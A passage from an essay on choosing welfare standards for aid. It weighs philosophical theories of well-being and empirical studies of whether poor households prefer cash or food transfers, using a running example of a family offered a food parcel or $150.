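The classification also depends on what pleasure is. Bentham tended to think of it as a sensation, but eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have no obvious sensation in common. Some philosophers therefore say that a pleasure is any experience the person wants to continue. On that account, the father enjoys the football only if he wants the experience to continue, and hedonism becomes hard to distinguish from a theory about desires. For a dispute about aid, the important point is that a hedonist official can overrule a man's own opinion of what is good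 for him while insisting that welfare consists entirely of mental states.

### What people want

The theory that welfare consists in satisfying a person's actual preferences escapes Nozick's experience machine objection. A woman who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants from the machine, because there she only seems to write one. The theory also allows for people who care about something other than how they feel, such as the professional tennis player in Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), who no longer finds tennis much fun but wants to see how good she can get.

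Another reason economists adopted this standard is that choices are easier to observe than feelings. A government that used it would collect prices, purchases and answers to offers like the ones that revealed the household's $130. The household would accept $130 in cash instead of the parcel, so by this standard $150 in cash is better for it.

People want things that do them no good, which is a problem for the desire theory. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes the addict wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which is always free and available. If satisfying more desires always made a life better, it would be a good idea to start taking the drug. Defenders reply that desires about one's life as a whole should come first, and hardly anyone wants to be an addict. In another of Parfit's cases, you meet a sick stranger on a train and hope that he recovers,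 and he does, but you never hear of it. It is hard to believe that his recovery makes your life better, so defenders usually try to limit the theory to desires about the person's own life. The household's gift to the church shows how hard it is to decide which desires those are.

Another objection to defining benefit as getting what we want goes back to Aristotle. We want things because we think they are good, so wanting them cannot be what makes them good. Defenders of the desire-based view can reply that people want many things, such as another half-hour of football, without first judging them good. This reply is less convincing for health, since few people would think health was good for them merely because they wanted it.

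### What people would want if they knew more

An orphan grows up in a monastery. He could stay as a monk or work outside as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what the other lives would be like. He gets what he wants, but he might have been much better off as a gardener. Cases like this support Brandt and Railton's view that a person's welfare depends on his informed preferences.

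To apply this standard, an agency could explain to the parents what a better diet would do for their child and then repeat the offers. If they now wanted $160 to give up the parcel, the parcel would be better for them than $150 in cash. A government would look at the choices of well-informed people, or inform a random group and see whether it chose differently. This is harder than recording what people buy, but Fumagalli argues that ease of measurement should not determine which standard to use, because actual preferences often rest on false information.

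The standard counterexample is John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her if she is well informed and has no neurosis. Others take the case as proof that the theory is wrong. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, raises the separate problem that nobody has said clearly what full information would be, or whether to consult the person's fully informed self at 18, 50 or 85. An agency can partly avoid this problem by asking only whether a few specific facts would change the choice.

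Suppose the parents would want the parcel if they knew about the child's diet, but nobody tells them and they go on wanting cash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that on a true desire theory the parcel does not yet benefit them, because they do not want it. Anyone who says it does benefit them is treating the food as good for them whether or not they want it, and using the desire they would have only as evidence of that. An official who defends the parcel by saying the parents "would want it if they knew" should at least consider telling them about the diet.

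### A person's values

Raibley objects that many desire theories treat satisfying an urge to knock down icicles as no less beneficial than succeeding at what a person cares about most. On his theory, people benefit when they knowingly realise their values through their own activity. To value something, a person must have a lasting favourable attitude to it, regard that attitude as part of who she is, and let it guide what she does.

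On this view, the television may count for little, except perhaps to some football supporters, and the $20 for the church may count for a lot. Feeding the children well may also count for a lot if the parents see themselves above all as providers. But their own part in it matters under this theory, because parents who find a parcel on the doorstep have not provided the meal in the way that parents who shop for it and cook it have.

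One objection is that people can hold values that are bad for them. A mother who takes pride in eating last realises one of her values every time she goes hungry. Raibley replies that a person's drives and emotional responses are also part of what makes her an agent, and that her welfare depends partly on whether her values fit with them. Another objection is that self-sacrifice becomes hard to make sense of, because giving money to a cause you value would always be good for you. Conly, who favours subjective theories, thinks most people's goals include moral ones and that living up to those goals makes people better off. On that view, the gift to the church benefits the family as well as costing it money.

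A government would have to ask people what matters most to them and how far they manage to live accordingly. Surveys more often ask how satisfied people are with their lives as a whole, which is easier to ask. The answers can mislead, because people who are hard to please give low scores however well things go, and people can raise their scores by lowering their standards. Raibley adds that the wording of the question and comparisons with other people also affect the answers.

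### Objective lists

An objective list names several things, often including knowledge and friendship, that are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The best argument for such a list is that it explains why people want these things, namely that they are worth having. It also explains the orphan monk's loss, and how education can be good for a child too young to want it. Some theorists say the entries belong together because they develop human nature, while others say only that each is good in its own way.

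Critics call this élitist. Railton thought that a person's good must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware, and that anything else would be "an intolerably alienated conception". If evening classes do not appeal to the father and never would, it is odd to insist that what he learns there makes his life better for him. Supporters can answer with a hybrid theory, on which knowledge benefits only those who want or enjoy it, though Raibley objects that hybrids still do not explain what the items on the list have in common. Supporters can also add autonomy to the list. Even an élitist theory of welfare does not entitle anyone to interfere, since someone can believe that opera would be better for the father than football and also that nobody may stop him watching football.

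Whether the list favours the parcel or the cash depends on how its items are weighted. The food does more for health, but the cash may do more for friendship, religious fellowship and autonomy. A government would have to combine figures such as life expectancy, calorie intake and literacy. An official who says that her list favours the parcel should be able to say how many days of illness avoided would outweigh a month of choosing for oneself.

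### Capabilities

Amartya Sen judges how people are doing by their freedom to live in ways they have reason to value. He calls the things a person manages to be or do, such as being well nourished, her *functionings*, and the combinations of functionings open to her are her *capability*. Wells (2013), in *Reasoning About Development*, illustrates the point with Gandhi's 1932 fast. Gandhi was poorly nourished because he chose not to eat, for a moral cause, though he was free to. A man who has no food may be just as poorly nourished, but he lacks that freedom.

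For the adults in the household, this standard favours cash. Cash lets them have any combination of food and other goods that they could have with the parcel, provided the local shops stock the food, and also lets them choose less food and more of something else. But the youngest child does not control the money. Her chance of being well nourished depends on what her parents buy, so it makes more sense to judge her benefit by the functioning itself, and on that measure the parcel does better.

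Critics call the capability approach illiberal, because it is not neutral about what a good life is, and they also call it vague. Sen has been reluctant to fix a list of the capabilities that matter and prefers to leave the choice to public reasoning. Martha Nussbaum thinks this leaves too much open, and has drawn up a list of ten central capabilities. She also wants to drop Sen's distinction between a person's well-being and her agency, meaning her pursuit of goals that may have nothing to do with her own good. Wells replies that Sen was offering different ways of looking at a case rather than a single theory. Gandhi's fast, for example, looks different when judged by its effect on his nutrition than when judged by its political purpose. That is a fair defence of Sen, but an organisation choosing between cash and food still needs to know which perspective should decide the matter.

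Data on capability are harder to get than data for an objective list. An investigator can weigh a child, but for capability she also has to find out what else people could have done, such as whether a woman who stays at home could have taken a job and whether her husband would have let her.

### Preferences as evidence

An agency cannot wait for philosophers to agree, so several writers have tried to guide policy without settling what welfare is. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject the idea that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, since people often care about things other than their own interests and often have false beliefs. They still think economists can use preferences as evidence of welfare. By contrast, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* is about theories on which welfare consists in satisfying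 the right preferences. On the evidential view, the household's $130 is useful but fallible evidence of welfare.

Preferences are good evidence of welfare only under three conditions, which Hersch sets out in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and choose with their own good in mind. A mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger meets the first two conditions but not the third. The household may not meet it either. If the parents want the $20 for the church because they care about the church, their preference for cash is weaker evidence about their own welfare. On a theory of welfare based on values, however, giving that $20 may benefit them more than most of what they buy.

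Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, concludes that where the conditions fail, there is little reason to satisfy preferences. He argues that economists can tell whether people are good judges of their welfare without a theory of what welfare is, by relying on platitudes such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad for them. Hersch points out that where a platitude applies, economists don't need to look at choices at all. On a more charitable reading, economists can use platitudes to learn in what kinds of situation people choose well, and then trust choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester.

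Hersch's main objection is that the same reasoning would justify using other measures. Platitudes also suggest that people often know how satisfied they are with their lives, and that literacy and a long life are usually good for them. Imagine that a trial of the parcel produced these averages:

| Measure | With $150 in cash | With the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waking time the adults spend in an unpleasant state | 18% | 20% |
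| Value of the transfer to the adults, in cash | $150 | $130 |
| Adults' satisfaction with life, out of 10 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Youngest child's days of illness in a year | 14 | 11 |

The figures conflict, so it matters which is the best guide to welfare, and the evidential view gives no general reason to prefer the $150 and $130 to the other rows. The view is still of some use, because we can check whether each measure meets its conditions. We can learn almost nothing about a toddler's welfare from the adults' offers, and little from her days of illness about whether her parents would rather have television. But even if every row is a good guide to something, someone will have to decide how much each of those things matters.

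### Deferring to the people concerned

Hausman and McPherson consult preferences as evidence of welfare, not out of respect for the people who hold them. If a nutritionist could predict the household's welfare better than the household could, the household's wishes would lose their authority as evidence. The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius start from respect for persons. In 2015 they defended *pragmatic subjectivism*, the view that policy aimed at welfare should promote what its beneficiaries see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for people who agree with Aristotle. They argue that policymakers should do this even if welfare is objective, because philosophers have debated the question for thousands of years without reaching a consensus, and a government should not commit its citizens to one side.

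Pragmatic subjectivism judges benefit by a person's values about her own welfare, so it does not require the government to satisfy every preference. If the mother thinks that her family's health is what makes her own life go well, but buys the television subscription out of habit, pragmatic subjectivism may favour the food. To apply this standard, an agency would have to ask people what they think makes their lives go well before asking what they would like to receive.

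Respect for persons supports this view up to a point, since it is insulting to be told that a programme is for your benefit when you see no benefit in what it promotes. But respect may require more, or something different. The mother may want to use the money to help her sister, and think this is nobody else's business. An agency that respects her might let her decide, without asking whether the sister's rent is part of the mother's welfare. Somebody who thinks welfare is objective can also say that respecting people sometimes means being honest with them about their mistakes, though an agency can argue with people about their mistakes without giving them a parcel instead of money.

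Sunstein looks for a rule that people with different theories of well-being could all accept. He proposes that outsiders presume each of us is "the best judge of what will promote our own well-being", as long as we have adequate information and are sufficiently free of bias. He is saying how outsiders should treat people, not that people always judge best. The presumption no longer holds if someone's choices lead to a life that is bad on any reasonable account, such as a painful, brutal or short one. Sunstein thinks this should rarely happen, because the range of acceptable lives is wide.

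He makes the presumption more specific by proposing four ways to find out what parents would choose. An agency could ask them after telling them about the child's diet. It could require an explicit choice, so that nobody gets the parcel merely by failing to fill in a form. It could ask well before the payment is due, when parents are less tempted by what they could buy that day. And it could show them a budget for the whole month, so that the rent is as easy to notice as the food.

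The economist Douglas Bernheim would defer more firmly. He distinguishes direct judgements, about what people care about for its own sake, from indirect ones, about how to get it. If a woman who wants an apple picks the wrong box and gets a pear, she has made an indirect mistake, and outsiders may help her correct it. Her liking for apples is direct, and an analyst who thinks she likes them too much merely has a different opinion. Sunstein answers that almost any choice can be redescribed as indirect. The woman wants an apple because she wants a good snack, and a good snack because she wants a good afternoon. The official can likewise say that the parents really want a good life for their family, so their choice of cash is only a means to it and may be a mistake. The more abstractly we describe people's aims, the easier it is to claim to respect those aims while overruling their choices.

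### Couples, neighbours and children

None of these three views explains how to combine benefits to different people. Suppose the mother would rather have the parcel and the father would rather have the cash. On the evidential view, their preferences are evidence about two different people, and the household's figure of $130 may not be right for either of them. For a pragmatic subjectivist, each parent's own idea of a good life sets the standard for that parent, which gives no way to weigh her good against his. Sunstein's questions may show that 60% of informed families choose cash. That is a reason to make cash the usual form of aid, but it does not show that cash is better for the other 40%. An agency can avoid weighing one family's good against another's by letting each family choose, but it cannot do this as easily for a husband and wife who share a household.

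Children pose a harder problem. A two-year-old has no considered values and no views about what makes her life go well, so under pragmatic subjectivism the agency has nothing to defer to. Deferring to her parents instead shows respect for them, but it may not benefit her. Sunstein's presumption covers only choices that people make about themselves. The evidential view does better here because it allows the agency to treat the parents' choice as evidence of her welfare. Parents know their child, usually love her, and see her every day. Their choice is good evidence if they are choosing for her sake and understand what the food would do for her, but poor evidence if they are choosing mostly for their own enjoyment, such as watching football.

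Some philosophers conclude that children need a different theory of welfare from adults. Anna Alexandrova has defended separate accounts for separate contexts, including one of child well-being. Fumagalli answers that researchers often cannot say what is good for children without some view of what is good for people in general. The family's case gives him some support. An agency might measure the child's welfare by her health and her parents' welfare by their preferences. It would still have to decide whether three days of illness for her matter more than a year of television for her parents, and it could not do this using either account alone.

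### What could count as evidence for a standard

A trial can show how the parcel affects health or satisfaction, but not that welfare consists in either one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every theory of welfare ultimately depends on reflective judgement about cases like the experience machine and the orphan monk. Facts can still matter indirectly, by showing that a judgement is unreliable. If people refused the machine only because they dislike any great change, their refusal would be weaker evidence against hedonism. A psychologist could test this by asking other people whether they would leave a machine they had been in all along.

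Researchers who study well-being disagree about where to start. Some want *theory first*, meaning that philosophers should work out what welfare is and scientists should then find ways to measure it. But philosophers have not finished working out what welfare is, and their theories have become more intricate, which makes them harder to turn into a survey.

Others, such as the economist Richard Layard, put *measurement first*. They collect direct measures of how people are doing, look for what those measures correlate with, and refine them without waiting for a theory. This has produced a great deal of data, but Fumagalli points out that the measures often give conflicting results. Better instruments will remove some of these conflicts, but no instrument can resolve those that arise because one researcher is trying to measure feelings and another people's verdicts on their lives. A strong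 correlation between life satisfaction and smiling does not show that either is what makes a life good.

Alexandrova, Hersch and Tiberius are among those who favour *mutual adjustment*, in which theories and measures correct each other. They compare welfare with temperature, since scientists improved their idea of temperature and their thermometers together. Fumagalli replies that calling a life good, unlike calling a room warm, is an evaluation, so success with thermometers gives little reason to expect success with welfare. He adds that researchers can adjust theories and measures to fit each other in many ways. Economists might settle on an account based on preferences and psychologists on one based on satisfaction, and each could be internally coherent.

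Fumagalli would let philosophers say what welfare is but require their theories to be useful to scientists. He would also let researchers draw on several theories at once. He thinks people exaggerate how far the theories disagree. The leading ones all imply that health usually makes people better off, for example, so an agency can be confident that a vaccine does children good without choosing between them. He concedes that such agreement helps much less when a policy trades health against happiness. The parcel is such a policy, so the household and the official may need to argue about which standard to use.

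### Choosing a standard for the wrong reasons

The easiest mistake to spot is choosing the standard after seeing the results. An agency that had the figures from the imaginary trial could report days of illness and call the parcel a success, or report what the adults would pay and call cash a success. Before anyone collects the data, the agency should write down which measure it will use to judge the results, and why.

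Convenience is another bad reason for choosing a standard. Weighing children is easier than asking parents what they live for, so programmes tend to end up treating weight as the whole of welfare. Fumagalli allows that a measure may be worth using because it is practical, but being practical does not show that it measures what matters.

We can also ask whether the official would accept the same standard for herself. If she thinks her salary is good for her because she can spend it as she likes, but judges the household's transfer by calories, she needs to explain the difference. She might have a good explanation, since she is not malnourished and her children may be grown up. If her only explanation is that the recipients are poor, she still needs to explain why poverty should change what makes a life go well.

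## Finding out what recipients want

On most of the standards in the last section, a household's wants either determine what is good for it or are evidence of what is good for it, so the agency needs to know what the household wants. It can watch what people choose, find out how much money they would give up for something, ask which of several options they prefer, or ask how satisfied they are or expect to be. These methods can give different results for the same family, which may seem to want food by one method and cash by another.

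### Choices with something at stake

When a father spends his own money on rice, he gives up whatever else the money would have bought, so his purchase is usually better evidence of what he wants than a remark to an interviewer. But it shows only that he preferred rice to the available alternatives, as he understood them. If the nearest shop stocks little except rice and cooking oil, his shopping can't show whether he would rather have vegetables. Similarly, a family that never applies for food aid may not want it, or may not know they qualify.

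Offers of money can show how strongly people want something. Abbink, Datt and colleagues (2024), in *Deadweight Losses or Gains from In-kind Transfers*, measured willingness to pay for rice in poor neighbourhoods of Nashik, a city in western India. One person in each of 250 households chose between 5 kg of rice and each of nine amounts of cash, from 50 to 500 rupees. The respondent then drew one of the amounts from a bag and received whatever she had chosen at that amount, so it was in her interest to answer truthfully. The rice cost 160 rupees in local shops, and every household already bought at least 5 kg a month, so in theory nobody should have preferred it to 200 rupees in cash.

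Nearly 90% of the respondents were women, and their average willingness to pay for the rice was 179 rupees. Most were willing to pay less than that, since 54% chose cash when offered only 150 rupees. The average exceeds the shop price because in 14% of cases the woman chose rice even over 500 rupees, and the researchers counted her willingness to pay as 550. In about a third of cases, the woman took 50 rupees instead of rice worth 160. Both choices are equally hard to explain with the standard theory.

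The researchers think many women valued the rice highly because they did not control all of the household's cash. Suppose a woman buys the food out of her own budget and controls 80% of any extra cash the household gets. Free rice saves her 160 rupees, but she would need 200 rupees in cash to control 160 herself. Women in male-headed households did value the rice more, at 190 rupees on average, compared with 151 for women in female-headed ones.

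### A poor family and a rich one

Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. Imagine a family living on $200 a month, with a child who is often ill from dirty water. The parents would skip meals to pay $30 a month for a water filter. Another family lives on $10,000 a month and has clean tap water, but mildly dislikes the taste. It would pay $60 for the same filter and hardly notice the expense.

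| | Poor family | Rich family |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly budget | $200 | $10,000 |
| Willingness to pay for the filter | $30 | $60 |
| Share of the budget | 15% | 0.6% |

The rich family is willing to pay twice as much for the filter as the poor family. But if giving up 1% of its budget is an equal sacrifice for each family, the poor family wants the filter 25 times as much. The families' purchases cannot show that these sacrifices are equal, which was Robbins's objection to comparing different people's satisfactions. But anyone who adds up dollars is also assuming that a dollar matters equally to both families.

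This is much less of a problem when an agency compares two transfers to one household, because the $130 and the $150 would go to the same people. It becomes serious when the agency uses willingness to pay to decide which households or districts to help.

### What Medicaid is worth to its recipients

Recipients of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, do not buy it at a market price, so researchers have to infer what they would pay. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery among low-income uninsured adults for the chance to apply. *The Value of Medicaid* (Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer, 2019) used data from the lottery to estimate how insurance changed people's medical care, spending and health, and what those changes were worth to them.

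"The Value of Medicaid" estimates that recipients would pay between $0.50 and $1.20, depending on the method, for each dollar of Medicaid's net cost. Net cost was only 40% of total spending, because the other 60% in effect went to those who had been covering the unpaid costs of treating uninsured people. Each dollar of total spending was therefore worth about 20 to 48 cents to recipients, which suggests that on average they would rather have had the full amount in cash.

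The figure could be low even if recipients cared a lot about their health, because many could already get some care without paying the full price, and people with little money cannot pay much for anything. The estimates also depend on assumptions about how much people value protection against large bills, the part that varied most between methods.

### Choosing something other than happiness

An agency could instead ask recipients how satisfied they are with their lives after a transfer, or how satisfied they expect to be with each option. The first question measures how their lives turned out, including the effects of everything else that happened that year. The second asks for a forecast, which may be wrong, and even a correct forecast may not show which option the person would choose.

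In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would choose the options they expected to make them happier. They asked Americans to imagine decisions such as choosing between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed six. People said which option they would choose and which they thought would give them greater well-being. The two answers matched about 83% of the time. People's expectations about their family's happiness, their control over their lives, their social status and their sense of purpose helped to explain the differences.

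These people predicted that the option they chose would make them less happy, so they were not making an ordinary mistake about their own happiness. The choices in the study were imaginary, however, and some people might have chosen differently if the jobs had been real. Similarly, if the household's parents spent the cash on a cousin's schooling, they might get exactly what they want and report no gain in satisfaction.

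### Do recipients want cash?

Economists often assume that recipients prefer cash, but surveys have often found otherwise. They are also useful for studying choices that people don't face in a market, such as the one between saving lives and raising incomes in a survey in Ghana and Kenya, described in a later section. But the answers depend on what people think they are choosing between.

| Survey | The choice | Result |
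|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2006–2014 | How much of a payment to receive in cash and how much in food | 9–17% wanted only cash, depending on the year |
| Nine Indian states, 2011 | Subsidised food, or cash equal to its market value | 67% preferred food and 18% cash |
| Bihar, India, 2018 | Spending extra public money on cash for the poor, or on child health and nutrition | 13% chose cash and 86% health |
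| Tanzania, 2015 | Spending gas revenue on cash transfers or on public services | Two-thirds preferred services |

The Ethiopian figures come from the Productive Safety Net Programme, which gives food or cash to about eight million people, most of them in return for labour on public works. Hirvonen and Hoddinott (2018), in *Payment modality preferences*, analysed five rounds of a survey covering 3,649 households that had received its payments. On average, 45% wanted only food and 12% only cash. Many wanted food even though it was harder to collect. In 2014, the typical recipient took two hours to reach the pay point for food and one hour for cash, and 29% of food recipients had to sleep there overnight, compared with 8% of cash recipients.

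The interviewers did not say that the two forms of payment were worth the same, and often they weren't. Officials set the cash rate once a year to match the price of 3 kg of cereal for each day of work, and for much of the period they used national prices. Where grain cost more than the national average, or its price rose during the year, the food was worth more than the cash. The survey is good evidence that people wanted food from this programme, but weaker evidence that they would prefer it to cash of equal value.

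The Indian survey, which Khera organised and reported in *Revival of the Public Distribution System* (2011), dealt with this problem. Investigators asked 1,227 rural households to imagine that the local ration shop closed and the government paid them the market value of their rations each month instead. The investigators explained that the payment would rise with prices and, if they needed to draw out a respondent's reasons, argued for the option the respondent had rejected.

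An average of 67% preferred food, but the share varied widely between states. In Andhra Pradesh, 91% preferred food. In Bihar, where some households had received their rations only three times in the past year, 21% preferred food and 54% cash. People were comparing cash with the ration system they knew, so they valued a promise of food less where the shop often failed to supply it. The investigators also skipped households without the right ration card, so the survey does not show what people excluded from the system would have preferred.

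### Cash or working public services

Khemani, Habyarimana and Nooruddin, in *What do poor people think about direct cash transfers?*, told about 3,800 people in rural Bihar to suppose that their local area had received extra public money. Only 13% chose cash for the poor over children's health and nutrition services, while 35% chose it over better roads. Yet Bihar was also the state where most people in Khera's survey preferred cash to rations. The surveys took place seven years apart and sampled different people, but even one person could consistently prefer cash to unreliable rations and a clinic to cash.

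The Tanzanian poll asked 2,000 people how the government should use the revenue it expected from newly discovered natural gas. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues combined the poll with an experiment in which some respondents learned about the gas industry and discussed the options at length. According to *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, support for handing out cash fell sharply in this group, and support for spending on social services rose.

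The Center for Global Development's *Do the Poor Want Cash Transfers or Public Services?* (2019) objects that such questions confuse what people would like with what the money could buy. Almost anyone would like a working health system, but a small cash transfer would not pay for one. Tanzania's existing programme gave each household about $7 a month, while an average secondary school teacher earned $167, so employing one more teacher would take the transfers of about 24 households. Respondents who don't know this may think they are choosing between cash and a government that works. The essay suggests asking people to choose between options that cost the same, such as $20 a month and ten more minutes of teaching a day.

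Khemani replies in *Outsized focus on cash transfers is missing the point* that the questions were meant to show whether poor people want public money spent on private benefits or on shared services, not which policy they would choose in a referendum. That is a reasonable use of the answers, but they cannot help an official choose between a $150 parcel and $150 in cash, because both are private benefits. Even the Tanzanian discussions do not fully resolve the objection, because learning about the gas industry is different from learning how many teachers a given sum would pay for.

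### Why people ask for food

In 2018, interviewers asked recipients in the Ethiopian programme to explain their preferences. Of those who wanted at least part of the payment in food, 59% said that the cash would not buy as much grain, while 51% of those who wanted at least part of it in cash said that cash would buy more. Most people in both groups were therefore judging the payments by how much grain they would get, and disagreed about how much the cash would buy.

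Another 22% of those who wanted food said that cash was easier to misuse because people can spend it all at once. Indian respondents also mentioned this danger, along with crowded banks, late payments and distant markets. Those who preferred food lived an average of 5.6 km from the nearest market, compared with 3.7 km for those who preferred cash. Outlook India's *Food Vs Cash*, an article by the survey team, reports that few people said men would spend the money on drink, and that those who did were often men who drank.

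Many people also feared that prices would rise. Gadenne, Norris and colleagues (2023), in *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance*, show why this can be a good reason to prefer food even when the cash is worth as much on average. Suppose the parcel costs $100 in the shops in half the months of the year and $200 in the other half. Its average cost is $150, the same as the cash transfer. But the household is closer to going hungry when food is dear, so an extra dollar helps it more in those months. In this example, an extra dollar is worth one unit of benefit in a cheap month and 1.5 units in a dear one:

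| | Cheap month | Dear month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop price of the parcel | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Benefit of $150 in cash | 150 | 225 | 375 |
| Benefit of the parcel | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The parcel does more good because it is worth most when the household most needs help. For a fairly small transfer of food that the household would have bought anyway, the parcel's average monthly advantage equals the covariance between its price and the value of an extra dollar. Here that is 12.5 units a month, or 25 over the two months. If the household grew rice for sale, high prices might make it richer. The covariance could then be negative, which would make cash the better insurance.

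To find out which case is more common, Gadenne and colleagues used data on more than 500,000 Indian households. They assumed that an extra rupee matters more to people who are not getting enough calories. When the market price of rice was 10% higher, the share of households getting enough calories was 1.3 percentage points lower, and poorer households accounted for all of the difference. An extra 100 rupees' worth of subsidised rice from India's Public Distribution System made calorie intake 68% less sensitive to the market price.

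These results show that poor households would benefit from protection against price rises, not that food is better than cash overall. Cash that rose with local prices would protect them too, though governments often lack up-to-date figures for each market. Khera's respondents were told to imagine cash of this kind, so fear of rising prices would have given them no reason to choose food if they had believed the payments would keep up. Some didn't believe it. Ratan Lal, from Himachal Pradesh, predicted that the government would raise the payments "only when elections are due".

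A preference for food can therefore depend on what people expect from markets or think of officials, and may change when the facts change. Between 2006 and 2008, food prices rose so fast in Ethiopia that the programme's daily wage lost about half its purchasing power, despite an increase from 6 to 8 birr. The share of households wanting only food rose from 37% to 60%, then fell back to 40% by 2014. Support for mostly food payments rose by 21 percentage points in 2008, but differences in recorded local prices accounted for only about 4 of those points, after allowing for household characteristics. People may also have been reacting to prices they expected, or to something else that happened that year.

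If the household asks for the parcel, the official should ask whether it would still want food if the cash reliably kept up with prices and there was a market nearby. If the answer is no, the household wants protection from high prices, which the agency may be able to provide in more than one way.

### Checking the answers

People tend to favour whatever they already receive. In an experiment in Ecuador that Gadenne and Singhal describe, researchers randomly assigned households to receive cash, food or vouchers. Afterwards, 77% of the cash group wanted future transfers entirely in cash, while 55% of the food group wanted only food and 56% of the voucher group wanted only vouchers. Because assignment was random, the groups should have had similar tastes at the start. An agency that surveys only its food recipients may therefore mistake familiarity for a settled preference. Some recipients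 may also fear that asking for something different will end the programme.

Asking the same question in more than one way is also useful. When pollsters asked Tanzanians whether the country should use its gas to make fuel and electricity cheaper, a strong majority said yes. But the Center for Global Development reports that when the choice was between cheaper electricity and selling the gas to pay for other things, a majority preferred to sell. If people change their answer when they hear what they would have to give up, the first version of the question measured only whether they liked the idea.

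The agency can also vary the amount of cash it offers. In a later Indian survey, many people still preferred rations to cash worth twice as much. They may have valued the food at more than double its market price, or they may have doubted that the money would arrive or worried about who would control it. The agency could find out by making a few real payments and repeating the offer, or by asking each adult in private.

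The household's answer may also change over time for good reason. If in May the household would accept $130 instead of the parcel, but in August it wants $170, the agency should check whether food prices have risen before concluding that the household doesn't know what it wants.

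## Testing whether wants are a sound basis for policy

Even if the agency is sure that the household prefers $150 in cash to the parcel, an official can object that the parents are wrong about what would do them good, which would make their preference poor evidence of their welfare. A taxpayer can object that even if the parents know exactly what is good for them, other people may have little reason to pay for it. Showing that the parents are well informed and never regret their purchases would answer the official's objection but not the taxpayer's.

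### Missing information

The economist in Oliboni's thought experiment has already taught the buyers about the dangers of leaded paint, but they could still be missing some other fact. A mother may know that lead is dangerous but not that this tin contains any, or she may believe that paint is safe until it peels. The economist could visit homes to see where the paint went and ask people why they chose it. Paint on roofs would support Oliboni's guess that the buyers know what they are doing. Paint on a cot, bought by a mother who thought dry paint was harmless, would point to a mistake. If she knew the risk but unleaded paint cost as much as a week's food, her choice might shock an outsider, but it would not rest on a false belief.

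Oliboni also argues from how paint companies behave. Companies spend heavily on persuading customers, so if the makers of unleaded paint haven't won these buyers over, then persuading them is probably very expensive, or they don't switch even when convinced. This argument is weaker than the one about roofs. A company that sells both kinds of paint has little to gain from announcing that one is poisonous, and a company that sells only the safe kind would be paying for a campaign that also helps its rivals. The lack of such campaigns is therefore evidence about how profitable persuasion is, but not very good evidence about what buyers would want if persuaded.

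To test whether ignorance explains the choice of cash over the parcel, the agency could send a nutritionist to randomly chosen families. Parents may tell a nutritionist what she wants to hear, so the other families should get an equally long visit about something else, and a different person should offer both groups the choice a month later. If both groups choose cash equally often, the official needs another explanation of what the parents have got wrong.

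### Errors of reasoning and self-control

People can have all the facts and still choose badly. Economists usually call a choice irrational if it breaks one of three assumptions: that people's preferences are consistent, that their beliefs about probabilities are correct, and that they can work out what their choices imply (Acland, 2021, *Poverty, Irrationality, and the Value of Cash Transfers*).

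The failure that matters most for transfers is *present bias*, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In the standard model, a person values a plan at

*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + …),

where *u*₀ is the benefit today, *u*₁ the benefit one period later, and so on. The factor *δ* is ordinary impatience, which shrinks benefits a little more with each period of waiting. The factor *β* shrinks everything that isn't happening today by the same proportion. Take someone with a *β* of 0.8 and, for simplicity, a *δ* of 1. Offered $100 next month or $105 the month after, she chooses the $105, because *β* reduces both amounts equally. A month later the $100 is available immediately, while the $105 is worth only $84 to her, so she changes her mind.

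Impatience alone does not show that someone is making a mistake. Acland cites a study that found annual discount rates of 43% to 106% among Ethiopian farmers, and thinks rates that high are hard to explain without present bias. But a farmer with a sick child may have a good reason to take less money today instead of more later. Acland also discusses a study in which Carvalho, Meier and Wang compared low-income people surveyed just before payday with others surveyed just after. The groups differed in apparent present bias when they chose between sums of money, but not when they chose when to do a tedious task. The difference over money appeared only among people who had trouble borrowing, who may simply have needed the cash.

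Poor people's wants can also look odd to an official who has never lived on their income. Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2023), in *Customized Cash Transfers*, asked low-income households in rural Kenya how they would like to receive their money. Most wanted large, infrequent payments, and some wanted to wait for them, whereas safety-net programmes typically pay small sums regularly. Preferring a lump sum makes sense for a family that wants a metal roof and finds it hard to save, though an official might read it as an inability to budget.

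An experiment in Malawi provides better evidence of a self-control problem. In *Revising Commitments*, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) had people divide up future payments and later let them revise the split. People shifted more money towards the present if the first payment date was close, and if an earlier survey had found them to be present-biased. The researchers randomly assigned how close the date was, so people with a near date should have had no more emergencies than the others. Giné and colleagues concluded that some but not all participants had self-control problems.

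Mistakes are easier still to identify when the person's aim is known. In a laboratory game that Acland describes, researchers gave some players very few turns and let them borrow more from later rounds. These players borrowed so much that they scored worse than players with equally few turns who could not borrow. Since the aim was to score points, the borrowing was an error. A household has no score, so the agency needs to know what the parents are aiming for. If the mother chooses the parcel a month ahead but the cash on the day, the agency could ask her a week later which choice she is glad of, and whether she would like to be held to her earlier choice next time. A mother who asks for this judges that she chooses badly on the day.

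### Wants that have shrunk to fit

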